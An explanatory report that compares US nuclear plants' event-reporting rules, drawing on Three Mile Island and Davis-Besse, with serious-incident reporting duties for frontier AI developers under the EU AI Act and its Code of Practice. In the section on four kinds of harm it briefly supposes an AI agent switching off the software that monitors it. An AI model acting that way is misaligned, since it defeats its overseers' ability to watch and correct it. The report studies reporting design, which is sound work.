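# Event reporting by nuclear plants and serious-incident reporting by frontier AI developers

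## Why must nuclear operators and AI developers report events to a government?

Companies that run nuclear power plants in the United States must telephone their federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), within hours of certain events, and must send a written report on many of those events within 60 days. The rules go back to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models have had comparable duties only since 2025, under the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The reasoning is much the same in both fields. The company that operates a hazardous technology usually learns of trouble first, and if it isn't required to report it, the authorities may find out too late or never.

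### What the reports are for

The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual* gives two purposes for the nuclear reporting rules, which are to help in emergencies and to feed operating experience back into the plants. The telephone call, known as an event notification, serves the first purpose. An official who hears of an event within the hour can judge whether the reactor is in a safe condition, check the operator's advice to the state about protecting people nearby, and tell the press what is happening. The call need not be complete or even correct. If engineers later conclude that the event was not reportable, the operator calls again to retract the notification.

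The plant submits a written account, called a licensee event report (LER), once its staff have had time to work out what happened. The report describes root causes and corrective actions. NRC specialists read it alongside reports from other plants, looking for trends and for accident precursors, the kind of small events that come before large ones.

The accident at Three Mile Island shows what can happen when nobody passes such lessons on. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor system, had looked into an earlier near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not) in which operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He wrote a memorandum saying that luck had prevented something worse and urging that operators receive clear instructions. No instructions followed, and thirteen months later the operators at Three Mile Island made much the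 same mistake. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need for Change* (1979), treated the episode as typical of a system without "closure", in which people raised safety issues and studied them for a while but never carried them through to the staff who needed to know. Since the engineer had put his warning in writing, a duty to write things down would not have been enough without someone to receive the memorandum and act on it.

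Reports can also help a government hold a company responsible for harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine industries, including nuclear power, and concludes that few pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to call for conflicting designs. In its example, fear of a fine deters people from reporting to a voluntary scheme run by a regulator. Under a mandatory scheme, the company can also face a penalty for not reporting. This gives it a reason to report, though it is still tempted to interpret the rule narrowly.

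### The reactor and its licence

A power reactor splits uranium atoms to heat water, and the resulting steam drives a turbine. The process leaves radioactive material in the fuel, and the main danger is that this material escapes. Three barriers contain it. The first is the fuel rods, thin metal tubes that hold the uranium. The second is a steel vessel and a closed loop of pipes, which hold the rods and their cooling water. The third is a containment building around the other two, which at Three Mile Island had reinforced-concrete walls four feet thick.

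Dropping control rods into the core stops fission almost at once. But the material left in the fuel keeps decaying, and just after shutdown it still gives off about 6 percent of the heat that fission produced. Water has to keep carrying that heat away, or the fuel rods overheat and break. Each major system therefore has a backup. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island could pour about 1,000 gallons a minute into the core. Safety functions are the tasks that these systems must be able to perform, such as shutting the reactor down or removing its heat.

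Nobody may run a nuclear plant without a licence, and an applicant must analyse possible accidents before getting one. Thomas Pigford, a professor of nuclear engineering who sat on the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, described the test in a statement appended to its report. The applicant assumes a credible failure of some component, the loss of all external or all internal power, and the failure of the one other active component whose loss would do the most damage. It must then show that radiation beyond the site would stay within the permitted limits. The licence also comes with technical specifications, which set operating limits and equipment requirements for that particular plant. They include safety limits that the operator must not exceed and conditions under which it must begin shutting down the reactor.

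### The frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's law sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. During training, software adjusts billions of numerical values until the model predicts text well. Further training then rewards the answers and actions that the developer wants. Because engineers don't design the model part by part, they have to test it to find out what it can do.

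AI developers test their models largely through evaluations, which score a model on set tasks such as finding flaws in software or refusing to help with a weapon. A score measures behaviour on those tasks and is only an indication of how the model will behave elsewhere. Wei and Heim warn that capabilities may emerge unexpectedly after a model's release, and that audits before release may not prevent every incident.

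A model may also cause trouble before its release, because a developer's own staff often use it for programming and research before the public can. Many models now run as agents, with software that lets them choose actions and carry them out through tools such as a web browser or a command line, sometimes for hours without a person approving each step. An agent's mistake can change things on real computers. Wei and Heim list a case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. They also point out that knowledge of an incident may be split among the developer, the firm that built a product on the model and the user, whereas a nuclear plant's readings come together in one control room.

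### From Three Mile Island to the rules of 1983

The operators at Three Mile Island had the plant's readings in one room but misunderstood them. At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. Within seconds the turbine shut down and the control rods dropped, as designed. A relief valve also opened as designed, to let off pressure, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve's electric power had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms sounded within minutes. Cooling water drained through the valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes, while the operators cut back the emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water. By about 6:00 a.m. some of the fuel rods had ruptured.

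Supervisors declared a site emergency shortly before 7:00, and the staff began calling the NRC's regional office and others. An answering service took the NRC call and tried the duty officer and the deputy director at home, but both were on their way to work. The NRC learned of the accident when the office opened at 7:45. A Top 40 radio station in Harrisburg reported it at 8:25.

The answering service accounts for less than an hour of that delay. Almost three hours had passed before anyone at the plant declared an emergency. Two days later, when the plant and the agency had long been in contact, some NRC officials still misread a burst of radiation and recommended immediate evacuation. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the release had a negligible effect on physical health and that the most serious health effect was severe but short-lived mental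 stress. It put the financial cost at 1 to 2 billion dollars.

The NRC at first relied on non-binding requests. It had dedicated telephone lines installed in the control rooms, and it asked operators in bulletins and letters to call within one hour whenever a reactor was not in a controlled or expected condition. In several instances, operators did not call. The agency admitted in *Notification of Significant Events* (1980) that its requests had also not specified which events to report. On 29 February 1980, it put a binding rule into force without waiting for public comment. Section 50.72 of its regulations now had twelve triggers (the conditions that make an event reportable), ranging from the breach of a safety limit to a strike by security guards. Each required a telephone call within an hour.

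One trigger for a call was any automatic start of the plant's safety systems, including the system that drops the control rods. If the rule had existed a year earlier, the operators at Three Mile Island would have had to call the NRC about the automatic shutdown by around 5:00 a.m., roughly an hour before the first evidence of ruptured fuel. They could have made that call without understanding the accident. No one can know whether anyone at the NRC would then have spotted the open valve.

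Commenters found the rule vague in places and too broad in others, and the NRC came to agree with much of this criticism. *Immediate Notification Requirements of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors* (NRC, 1983) gives examples of reports the agency did not need. Operators had to call when a worker with chest pains went to hospital, when a security computer failed for a few minutes, or when a monitor reading rose a few percent with radiation still 100,000 times below the limit. The revised rule no longer required such reports. It kept the one-hour deadline for emergencies and events that might become emergencies, and allowed four hours for other reportable events.

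The agency reasoned that a deadline shorter than an hour might distract operators in the first critical minutes. It considered four hours short enough that the facts would still be fresh and that the people involved, rather than a later shift, would probably make the call. Congress had meanwhile directed the NRC to make immediate notification of serious accidents a condition of each plant's licence, so an operator that failed to report one could lose its licence.

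A companion rule, section 50.73, covered the written reports. Plants already filed LERs, and the NRC's *Licensee Event Report System* (1983) put them all under a single set of requirements. Much of the argument was about workload. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, estimated from one month's data that plants would have to write up 55 unplanned reactor shutdowns a month, or 660 additional reports a year, taking about 32 person-years of work. The NRC disputed the figure and kept the shutdowns on the list because it considered frequent demands on safety systems during routine operation significant in themselves. It gave way on other points, allowing operators 30 days to file a report after also considering 15, and leaving data on the reliability of individual components in a voluntary scheme that the Institute had agreed to manage. The NRC warned that more rules might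 follow if too few plants took part in the scheme.

Both rules took effect on 1 January 1984 and, as the NRC (2000) noted, saw only minor changes until the agency revised them around 2000. Operators now have one, four or eight hours to call the agency, depending on the event, and 60 days to submit a written report.

### The AI laws, 2024 to 2026

The AI laws are recent, and no single accident prompted them. As of July 2025, Wei and Heim had found only two jurisdictions that required reporting for general-purpose AI, China and the EU. China's 2023 regulation required companies to report illegal content to the government.

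The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. In July 2025 the European Commission published the Code of Practice, which those providers may follow to show that they comply. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against them, including with fines. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315. The EU requires providers to report a "serious incident", which it defines by the harm the event leads to. The three states define a "critical safety incident" as an event that meets any of four conditions.

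None of these laws requires a developer to obtain a licence for a model before training, using or releasing it. A reactor operator, by contrast, can compare the plant with documents that the regulator reviewed beforehand. A pressure reading beyond its limit, a backup pump out of service or a plant state missing from the safety analysis is a departure from that baseline, and the operator can report it even if no one has been hurt and the cause is unknown. The baseline has gaps. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the industry and its regulator had studied ruptures of large pipes at length but neglected the small leaks that could severely damage a core, as one did in that accident.

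An AI developer can consult its evaluation results and its own safety policies, but no regulator has approved a description of how the model should behave in operation. When an agent does something nobody at the company intended, the staff must first decide which standard, if any, it departed from.

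## What makes a nuclear plant event reportable, and how quickly?

Staff at a nuclear plant also have to decide whether an event departed from a standard, but they have two lists to check it against. Section 50.72 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, lists the events that require an event notification by telephone. The NRC last amended that section in March 2023. Section 50.73 lists the events that require an LER within 60 days of discovery. Many events appear on both lists, but some require only a call and others only a written report.

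| Trigger | Telephone call within | LER within 60 days | Does it take a reading past a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | 1 hour | Only if another trigger applies | Depends on the emergency plan |
| Emergency departure from the technical specifications | 1 hour | Yes | No |
| Shutdown that the technical specifications require | 4 hours of its start | Yes, if the plant completes it | Sometimes |
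| Other operation that the technical specifications prohibit | No call | Yes | Sometimes |
| Radioactive release above 20 times the concentration limits | No call | Yes | Yes |
| Unplanned action of the reactor protection system during a chain reaction | 4 hours | Yes | Usually |
| Emergency cooling water entering the reactor on a valid signal | 4 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Valid start of another listed safety system | 8 hours | Yes | Usually |
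| Seriously degraded barrier | 8 hours | Yes | Sometimes |
| Unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades safety | 8 hours | Yes | No |
| Event that could have prevented a safety function | 8 hours, if the problem still exists at discovery | Yes | No |
| One cause disabling several redundant sets of equipment | No call | Yes | No |
| Natural event, fire or other hazard that threatens the plant | No call | Yes | No |
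| Major loss of emergency assessment, response or communication capability | 8 hours | No | No |
| News release or notice to another agency about health, safety or the environment | 4 hours | No | No |
| Transport of a contaminated person to hospital | 8 hours | No | No |

Every plant's emergency plan has four classes of emergency: unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. A plant that declares one must tell state and local authorities, then call the NRC immediately afterwards, and no more than an hour after the declaration. For an alert or anything more serious, it must also start sending readings to the NRC over a data link within that hour.

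For other events, the operator must call as soon as practical and no later than the deadline. The deadline runs from the event or, if it is already over, from its discovery. During an event, the Code of Federal Regulations also requires the operator to report immediately any worsening of the plant's condition, the results of its assessments, and any plant behaviour that its staff do not understand.

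The triggers are briefly worded, and operators have sometimes disagreed with the NRC about what they cover. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* (NUREG-1022, Revision 3, 2013) explains how the staff interprets each trigger and gives examples, many from real plants. The guidelines are not binding, but an operator that follows them knows that the staff will accept its approach.

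### Numbers and licence limits

Only one trigger in either section has a numerical limit. A plant must file an LER if a release raises the concentration of radioactive material in the air outside its restricted area to more than 20 times the regulatory limit, averaged over an hour. A similar test, which excludes tritium and dissolved noble gases, applies to liquids where they enter a river, lake or sea. To average a 15-minute release over an hour, staff divide by four. For a release of several hours, they use the worst continuous 60 minutes.

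In one of the NRC's examples, a leaking tube let contaminated steam out through the vent of an auxiliary boiler. The steam condensed in the rain and settled on the buildings and yard, and a storm drain carried the contamination into a lake, where the concentration of caesium-137 was above the threshold. The NRC set this threshold below the one in its general radiation rules because it is more concerned with the breakdown in the plant's controls that let the material out than with the effect of the release.

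The NRC has deleted the telephone counterpart of this trigger, so the only trigger with its own numerical threshold also has the slowest deadline. A serious release would still lead to a quick call, for example if it made the plant declare an emergency or fell under the general radiation rules, which set tighter deadlines. The plant must also call within four hours if it plans a news release, or notifies another government agency, about a matter of health, safety or the environment. This duty can cover events that have little to do with reactor safety. A plant that told wildlife officials about an endangered sea turtle in its cooling-water structure also had to call the NRC, because the NRC has legal responsibilities for endangered species.

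Most of the relevant numerical limits are in each plant's technical specifications. These typically allow a piece of safety equipment to stay out of service for a set time, after which the plant must begin to shut down. The plant must call the NRC within four hours of starting such a shutdown, and must file an LER if it completes the shutdown. The NRC describes a plant where a battery charger failed a test while the reactor was at full power. The staff did not fix it within the two hours allowed, so they began to reduce power. They then repaired the charger and stopped the shutdown at 96 percent power. The plant had to call the NRC but did not have to file an LER.

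A plant must also file an LER if it has operated in a way that its technical specifications prohibit, even if the staff find out only afterwards. In another example from the guidelines, a routine test showed that a standby component did not work, and the staff traced the fault to an assembly mistake 30 days earlier. The specifications allowed seven days for repair and another eight hours to shut down, so the plant had been in breach for more than three weeks before anyone knew. If the staff had found no firm evidence of when the fault began, they could have assumed that it began at the time of the test, and the plant would not have had to report it under this trigger. The NRC uses this assumption to keep routine test failures out of the system. It also exempts breaches of purely administrative requirements, late tests that the equipment then passes, and breaches of a specification that the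 plant has since revised to allow the condition.

In an emergency, an operator may deliberately depart from its technical specifications, but only if the step is immediately necessary to protect the public and no adequate alternative within the specifications is apparent. The operator must then call within one hour, the shortest deadline for any event outside the four emergency classes.

For all of these triggers, staff check what happened against a document. This sometimes requires an instrument, but a maintenance log and a calendar can be enough.

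### When a protection system acts

The reactor protection system drops the control rods. Other systems inject emergency cooling water, start diesel generators or close valves in pipes that pass through the containment. All of these systems normally act automatically when a measured quantity reaches a preset value. The NRC wants them to work when needed and not to start without cause, so it collects reports of their activations, whether or not they were necessary.

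A plant must call within four hours if its protection system acts while the reactor is critical (sustaining a chain reaction). The same deadline applies if emergency cooling water enters the reactor's cooling loop on a valid signal, or should have entered it. For example, the water should have entered if a real drop in pressure required it but the operators had locked the pumps off. A valid start of any other system on the list requires a call within eight hours.

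An action is valid if a real plant condition triggered it or if an operator started the system on purpose. In an example from the NRC's training manual, an emergency diesel generator's start is valid if the voltage on a safety circuit has actually fallen, but invalid if a broken relay starts the generator while the voltage is normal. An action can be valid even if human error caused the condition that triggered it. When a technician accidentally caused a short circuit that cut the power to an essential circuit, and a generator started in response, the NRC counted the start as valid because the circuit had actually lost power.

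The plant must still report an invalid action of the protection system in a critical reactor by telephone within four hours. It has 60 days to report most other invalid actions, and it may do so by telephone instead of filing an LER. The exceptions, which it need not report, are actions that occurred after the staff had properly taken the system out of service or after the system had already performed its function.

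The rules exempt actions that are part of a planned test or procedure, but operators have sometimes read this exemption too broadly. At one boiling-water reactor, a breaker fault stopped both pumps that recirculate water through the core. A written procedure required the staff to shut the reactor down in that situation, and they did so without complications. The plant notified the NRC but then retracted the notification. After further discussion, the NRC and the plant agreed that the event was reportable because the shutdown was an unplanned response to the pump failure.

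In another case, a maintenance crew had to use a temporary wire to keep several safety systems from starting. The crew warned in writing that the wire might well lose contact, and the operators were briefed on what would happen if it did. The wire lost contact and the systems started. The plant did not have to call the NRC, because the signals were invalid, but it had to report the event within 60 days. The exemption applies only when the staff definitely expect the systems to start, and here they had known only that it might happen.

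### Barriers and unanalyzed conditions

Corrosion, cracks and design errors can do serious damage without setting off any protection system. A plant must call within eight hours, and file an LER, if an event or condition seriously degrades the plant or one of its three principal safety barriers.

The NRC applies this trigger to problems with materials, sometimes using numerical tests. A weld flaw counts if it fails the acceptance standards in an engineering code, and a containment leak counts if it exceeds the rate allowed by the technical specifications. Fuel rod failures are judged against the number engineers expected. At one plant, measurements of radioactivity in the cooling water suggested that between 6 and 12 rods had failed. Inspections after the shutdown found holes in about 300 rods, in 136 of the 157 fuel assemblies. Debris from an earlier repair had worn through the metal. The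 event was reportable because the failures were so widespread and so far above the expected number.

The same deadlines apply to an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety. When the NRC adopted this trigger in 1983, it said that plants should report a combination of out-of-service components only if the components have related functions or the effect on safety is significant. Taken literally, "unanalyzed condition" would describe a plant on almost any day, because some equipment is usually out of service for testing or repair and nobody has analyzed every combination.

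Whether a plant must report a void, a pocket without water in a pipe that should be full, depends on the void's effects. The plant need not report small voids that earlier analysis has shown to be harmless. It must report voids that could keep a system from removing enough heat from the core. It must also report voids in an instrument line if they cause a false reading that leads operators to misunderstand the state of the plant. Operators at Three Mile Island similarly misunderstood the indicator light for the relief valve. A reporting trigger that relied on the instrument would not work in such a case, because the instrument itself has failed.

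A plant must report missing fire barriers if the two sets of equipment for safely shutting down the reactor no longer have the required separation from each other. It does not have to report a missing piece of fire protection on one set if another set, in a different part of the plant, still has the required separation.

A plant often has to decide within hours whether an event is reportable. The NRC calls this process engineering judgement and allows it to take different forms. A technically qualified person can decide a simple case alone, while a complicated one may need a documented analysis. The NRC suggests recording who made the judgement, when and on what basis, but its rules do not require this. The Commission's policy is that a plant should report if in doubt.

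A mistaken report has few consequences for the plant. One operator called the NRC because fuel tests, which found 4 confirmed and 12 suspected leaks, seemed to show widespread damage. Further tests traced the suspicious readings to radioactive material trapped in deposits on the fuel. The operator retracted the notification, and the NRC considered this appropriate.

Relying on judgement also allows a reluctant company to decide that a problem is not significant. A separate regulation, section 50.9, limits this. Under it, a plant must notify the NRC within two working days if it identifies information as having significant implications for public health and safety and no other rule already requires a report. When the NRC adopted this regulation, it warned that a company could not avoid the duty by never "finding" information to be significant. The steps the company took to evaluate the information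 can be evidence that it thought the matter important.

### Failures that have not happened yet

A plant must report an event or condition that "could have prevented" a system from performing a safety function, whether or not the plant needed the system at the time. This requirement covers four functions: shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down, removing residual heat, controlling the release of radioactive material, and limiting the consequences of an accident. If the problem still exists when the staff discover it, the plant must call within eight hours. If the problem has ended but existed within the previous three years, the plant need only file a licensee event report (LER).

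The NRC takes "could have prevented" to mean a reasonable expectation that the system would have failed, since a looser reading would cover almost any fault. A plant must report if equipment required by its technical specifications was unable to do its job, the cause was an error, breakdown or defect, and no backup in the same system was working. It must report even if a different system could have done the same job. For example, a plant must report equipment failures that disable its own emergency power supply, even if electricity from the outside grid is still available.

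In one NRC example, a standby pump seizes during a test, and mechanics find the wrong lubricant inside. They then find the same lubricant in the backup pump. The plant must report the condition even though the backup pump has not failed, because it is reasonable to assume that it would have failed if run.

If only one of the pumps has the wrong lubricant, whether the plant must report depends on how the mistake happened and was found. The plant need not report if the procedure required a test of the first pump before anyone worked on the second, and that test clearly exposed the error, because the safeguard worked. But the plant must report if the procedure itself specified the wrong lubricant and the staff found out only when the first pump failed in use. The second pump was in good order throughout, but it would eventually have received the wrong lubricant too.

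Several unexplained failures can also be reportable when taken together. During tests at a reactor that was producing power, one control rod stuck. In further tests, 3 more rods would not drop into the core and 11 hesitated before they moved. The operator treated each failure as random and concluded that none was reportable. Later assessments showed that oil had contaminated the air supply and was causing the valves that release the rods to fail. In the NRC's view, a single stuck rod may be little evidence that others will stick, but several failures among redundant components are reason enough to expect that the safety function could fail. The operator should report them even if it does not yet know the cause.

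An operator's mistake can meet the same reporting criterion. If a safety system relies on a person to act, the NRC treats that person as a component of the system, so a failure to act counts like an equipment failure. If plants discover during ordinary work that their systems could interfere with one another, they must report it, but the NRC does not expect them to search for every such interaction.

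Backups protect a plant only if the same fault does not disable them all. Engineers call each independent set of safety equipment a train, and one train can normally perform the safety function on its own. The NRC requires an LER if a single cause disables two independent trains of one system, or at least one train in each of several systems. This applies even if a third train was still available and the safety function was never lost.

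At one site with two reactors, a valve in a main steam line did not move properly during a monthly test. The operator shut both reactors down and inspected the small valves that control all 16 main steam isolation valves. Every control valve contained a hard, sticky residue, as did unused spares in the warehouse. The cause was an incorrect lubricant. At another site, barnacles and other marine growth reduced the flow through two emergency water pumps. The staff discovered the two failures three days apart, but the NRC treated them as one reportable event because they had the same cause.

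A related trigger requires an LER if one cause could have disabled trains in different systems. It does not apply to normal wear. For example, two heat exchangers that needed cleaning were not reportable because the maintenance schedule already allowed for that amount of fouling.

### Threats and lost communications

A plant must file an LER for a storm, fire or other hazard that actually threatened its safety or significantly hampered staff in their safety duties. The NRC sets no wind speed or distance at which a tornado becomes reportable, and leaves the operator to weigh its size, location and path. A small brush fire in a remote corner of the site is not reportable if firefighters quickly control it, but a major forest fire that clearly threatens the plant is.

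A plant must also call the NRC within eight hours if it suffers a major loss of its ability to assess an emergency, respond to it beyond the site or communicate about it. This can happen while the reactor is running normally. At one plant, maintenance work severed a fibre-optic cable and cut off both the emergency telephone line to the NRC and the commercial telephones for about 90 minutes. The staff set up a microwave link to the company's load dispatcher, but the event was still reportable because the link didn't give the NRC a direct line to the control room.

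The NRC has deliberately not set a number of lost warning sirens that makes an event reportable. Losing 10 percent of the sirens in a densely populated area may matter more than losing half of them where few people live. The agency expects each plant to set its own threshold, based on where people live and how much the sirens' coverage overlaps. Plants have reported losing 12 of 40 sirens in one case and 28 of 54 in another. The company that must report therefore decides which losses are reportable, but it has to do so in advance and be able to explain its reasons.

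### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a reportable condition during a repair. The plant's reactor vessel has a domed lid, called the head, of steel 6.63 inches thick with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the head and connect to the machinery that moves the control rods. The NRC had issued a bulletin about cracks in such nozzles, and the plant inspected its own during a refuelling shutdown that began on 16 February. On 27 February, the plant told the NRC it had found signs of cracks right through the walls of three nozzles.

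According to the NRC's inspection report (2002), a machine cutting into one of the cracked nozzles unexpectedly rotated by 15 degrees on 5 March. The workers stopped it and found that the nozzle had tilted and was resting against its neighbour. On 6 March, the staff removed the nozzle and washed boric acid deposits off the head with hot water. They found a large cavity under the deposits, and the plant notified the NRC the same day.

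The cavity was 5 to 7 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide. The steel there had corroded all the way through, leaving only the lining to hold in the high-pressure water while the reactor was running. The lining was 0.24 to 0.38 inches thick and had bulged by about 0.12 inches. The designers had added it to resist corrosion and had not counted on it to contain pressure. Over the years, boric acid in the reactor water leaking through the cracks had eaten away the steel.

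The plant had relevant readings, because operators track "unidentified leakage", which is water that the cooling loop loses and that they cannot trace to a known source. The *Root Cause Analysis Report* on the damage charts this leakage day by day from June 2000 to February 2002, on a scale that ends at 0.4 gallons a minute. A trend can be a warning even when each reading looks acceptable by itself. An NRC task force later recommended action levels to identify adverse trends in unidentified leakage, with the agency becoming more involved as the leakage grew.

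Corrosion products had also collected on the fins of the air coolers and the filters of the radiation monitors, and some had come out of the inspection openings above the head, but the staff did not trace them to their source. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that the industry and the NRC considered this kind of corrosion in 1993 and concluded that it was unlikely to become extensive, because plants would detect leaking nozzles first.

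The cavity meets the criterion for a seriously degraded barrier, which requires a telephone call within eight hours and an LER. The vessel head is part of the barrier that holds the cooling water, and the NRC's inspectors described the damage as an unacceptable reduction in that barrier's margin of safety. The staff could see this by comparing the head with its design, without a leak rate or a radiation reading. The cavity was arguably also an unanalyzed condition, since the lining had been doing a job it was not designed to do, but the deadlines would have been the same.

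*Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the case, classes it as a near miss and notes that workers found the cavity by chance. Because of the reporting rules, the NRC learned of the cavity on the day it was discovered, but the rules could not help during the years when the steel was corroding and nobody had recognised the damage. The workers found the cavity only because of an inspection for nozzle cracks, a problem already found at other plants.

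### Triggers for new reactor designs

The list of safety systems in section 50.72 has separate entries for pressurized-water and boiling-water reactors, and mentions the hydroelectric equipment that supplies emergency power at a single station, Oconee. Some new designs cool the core with gas, liquid metal or molten salt, and may have no equivalent of these systems. Plants licensed under the NRC's 2026 framework for new reactor types, known as Part 53, therefore follow a different list, in section 53.1630 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*.

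It keeps older plants' one-hour deadline for reporting emergencies and emergency departures from the technical specifications. Plants still have four hours to report the start of a shutdown that the specifications require, or an unplanned action of the protection system in a critical reactor. They have eight hours to report a seriously degraded barrier or a major loss of emergency capability. For the four- and eight-hour reports, plants may use another method instead of the emergency telephone line if they confirm that the NRC received the report.

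The new section replaces the list of named systems with a four-hour trigger for any event that causes an unplanned movement, change of state or chemical interaction involving a significant amount of radioactive material within the plant. For example, if a reactor used fuel dissolved in molten salt and a large quantity leaked from one vessel into another, the operator would have to report the leak within four hours, whichever component had failed. Because the trigger describes the hazard and not the equipment, it can apply to very different designs. The section gives no figure for "a significant amount", so operators will have to use judgement here too.

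The NRC also made the trigger for unanalyzed conditions more specific by naming the analysis that staff should compare the plant with. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a plant must call within eight hours if it is in a condition "not analyzed under § 53.450" that significantly degrades its safety.

The new section has no equivalent of the older triggers for a news release, for taking a contaminated person to hospital, or for an event that could have prevented a safety function. If staff at a Part 53 plant found the wrong lubricant in both standby pumps, they would have to call immediately only if the discovery met another trigger, such as the one for a seriously degraded plant. During an event, they would still have to keep the NRC informed about plant behaviour they did not understand, but only if the information was "important", a word that does not appear in the older rule.

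## What must developers report under the EU AI Act?

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report a "serious incident", and an event counts as one only if it leads to one of four kinds of harm. By contrast, the operator of an older US nuclear plant must report that two standby pumps contain the wrong lubricant even if nobody has been harmed.

### Who must report, and to whom

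Article 55(1)(c) of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to track and document serious incidents. Providers must also report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and "as appropriate" to national authorities.

Only providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have this duty. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model may pose such risks because it is very capable or because it has a significant impact on the EU market for other reasons. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current Act, shows that the Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer in San Francisco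 that sells access to its model in Europe therefore has the same duty as one in Paris.

Providers must report "without undue delay", but Article 55 sets no deadline in hours or days. An AI provider that takes five weeks can therefore still argue that it had good reasons for the delay, whereas a reactor operator misses its deadline if it takes five hours to make a four-hour notification.

### Four kinds of harm

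Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI system, or another incident involving one, that directly or indirectly results in one of four outcomes. The EU amended much of the Act in July 2026 but left this definition unchanged. Because the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, it could arguably apply even when a system works as designed, for example if a criminal used it to plan an attack.

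One outcome is death or serious harm to the health of even one person. The Act does not specify how severe an injury must be or whether mental harm counts, but the EU's voluntary Code of Practice expressly includes mental harm. A user's severe mental breakdown after weeks of conversation with a chatbot could therefore qualify, although it might be hard to show that the chatbot led to it.

Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. If an AI agent shut down a regional power grid and engineers restored it six hours later, the disruption would be serious but probably not irreversible. The provider might still have to report the event if it had other consequences, such as a patient dying when a hospital lost power. The reporting rules for US nuclear plants don't require a disruption to be irreversible. The plant that lost its telephone lines for about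 90 minutes had to report the loss even though the lines came back.

The Act also counts as a serious incident any infringement of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights". This part of the definition omits the word "serious". Read literally, it would cover a single discriminatory decision by a hiring tool, or the unlawful disclosure of one person's data. The NRC, by contrast, limited its trigger for unanalyzed conditions to those that significantly degrade safety. Under the EU definition, staff must also make a legal judgement about whether someone has breached an obligation before they can decide whether to report.

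The remaining outcome is serious harm to property or the environment, for which the Act sets no monetary threshold. Wei and Heim's example of an AI system that deleted all of a company's code shows why it can be hard to decide whether an incident qualifies. The loss could ruin the company, but a provider might argue that code does not count as property under the Act, or that the company had a backup.

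DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined. Clearer terms would help with borderline cases, but the definition would still leave out incidents in which none of the four outcomes occurs, such as when an agent switches off the software that monitors it and staff stop it before it does anything else.

### How close the connection must be

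An AI system leads to harm directly if, for example, it controls a valve and floods a building. It can also lead to harm indirectly, through another person's decision, as when a doctor relies on its wrong answer and gives a patient the wrong drug. The Act sets no limit on how long the chain of causes may be, so it is unclear whether a provider should report a poisoning by someone who learned some basic chemistry from a chatbot a year earlier.

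A provider often will not know at first whether its model played a part. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires companies that sign the Code to report if they establish a causal link between their model and the harm, or suspect one "with reasonable likelihood".

The NRC uses a similar test of reasonable expectation for an event that "could have prevented" a safety function. Nuclear operators use it to judge whether a system would have failed if the plant had needed it, whereas AI providers judge whether their model contributed to harm that has already happened.

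### When the model is part of another company's product

The Act defines a serious incident in terms of an AI system, but Article 55 requires the provider of a model to report it. A model is the trained program that produces text or actions. A system is the working product, which may add an interface, instructions and tools. A developer that runs its own chatbot provides both. But if a bank builds a customer service agent on the developer's model and the agent causes serious harm, the incident involves the bank's system.

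On a narrow reading, the developer would report only incidents in its own systems. On a broader reading, it would report incidents in any system that contains its model. Some lawyers do not address the difference. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) paraphrases the definition as an incident or malfunctioning "of a GPAI [general-purpose AI] model". Samwald and colleagues take the broader view, since signatories must report if the "involvement of their model" led to the harm. The broader reading seems more sensible, because under the narrow one a developer that sold only access to its model would have almost nothing to report, however much harm its customers' products did.

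Under the broader reading, a developer must report events that it may never see itself. Signatories to the Code must therefore check police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, as well as their own records. They must also tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report an incident to the signatory or to the authorities. Reactor operators rarely need news reports to learn about events at their own plants.

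An agent that a developer's staff use internally also meets the Act's broad definition of an AI system, although a separate exclusion for research and testing before release may apply.

### The Code's deadlines

The Code sets the specific reporting deadlines that Article 55 lacks. They start when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, and they apply "save in exceptional circumstances".

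| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report within | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health | 15 days | Yes |
| Infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |
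| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | Yes |

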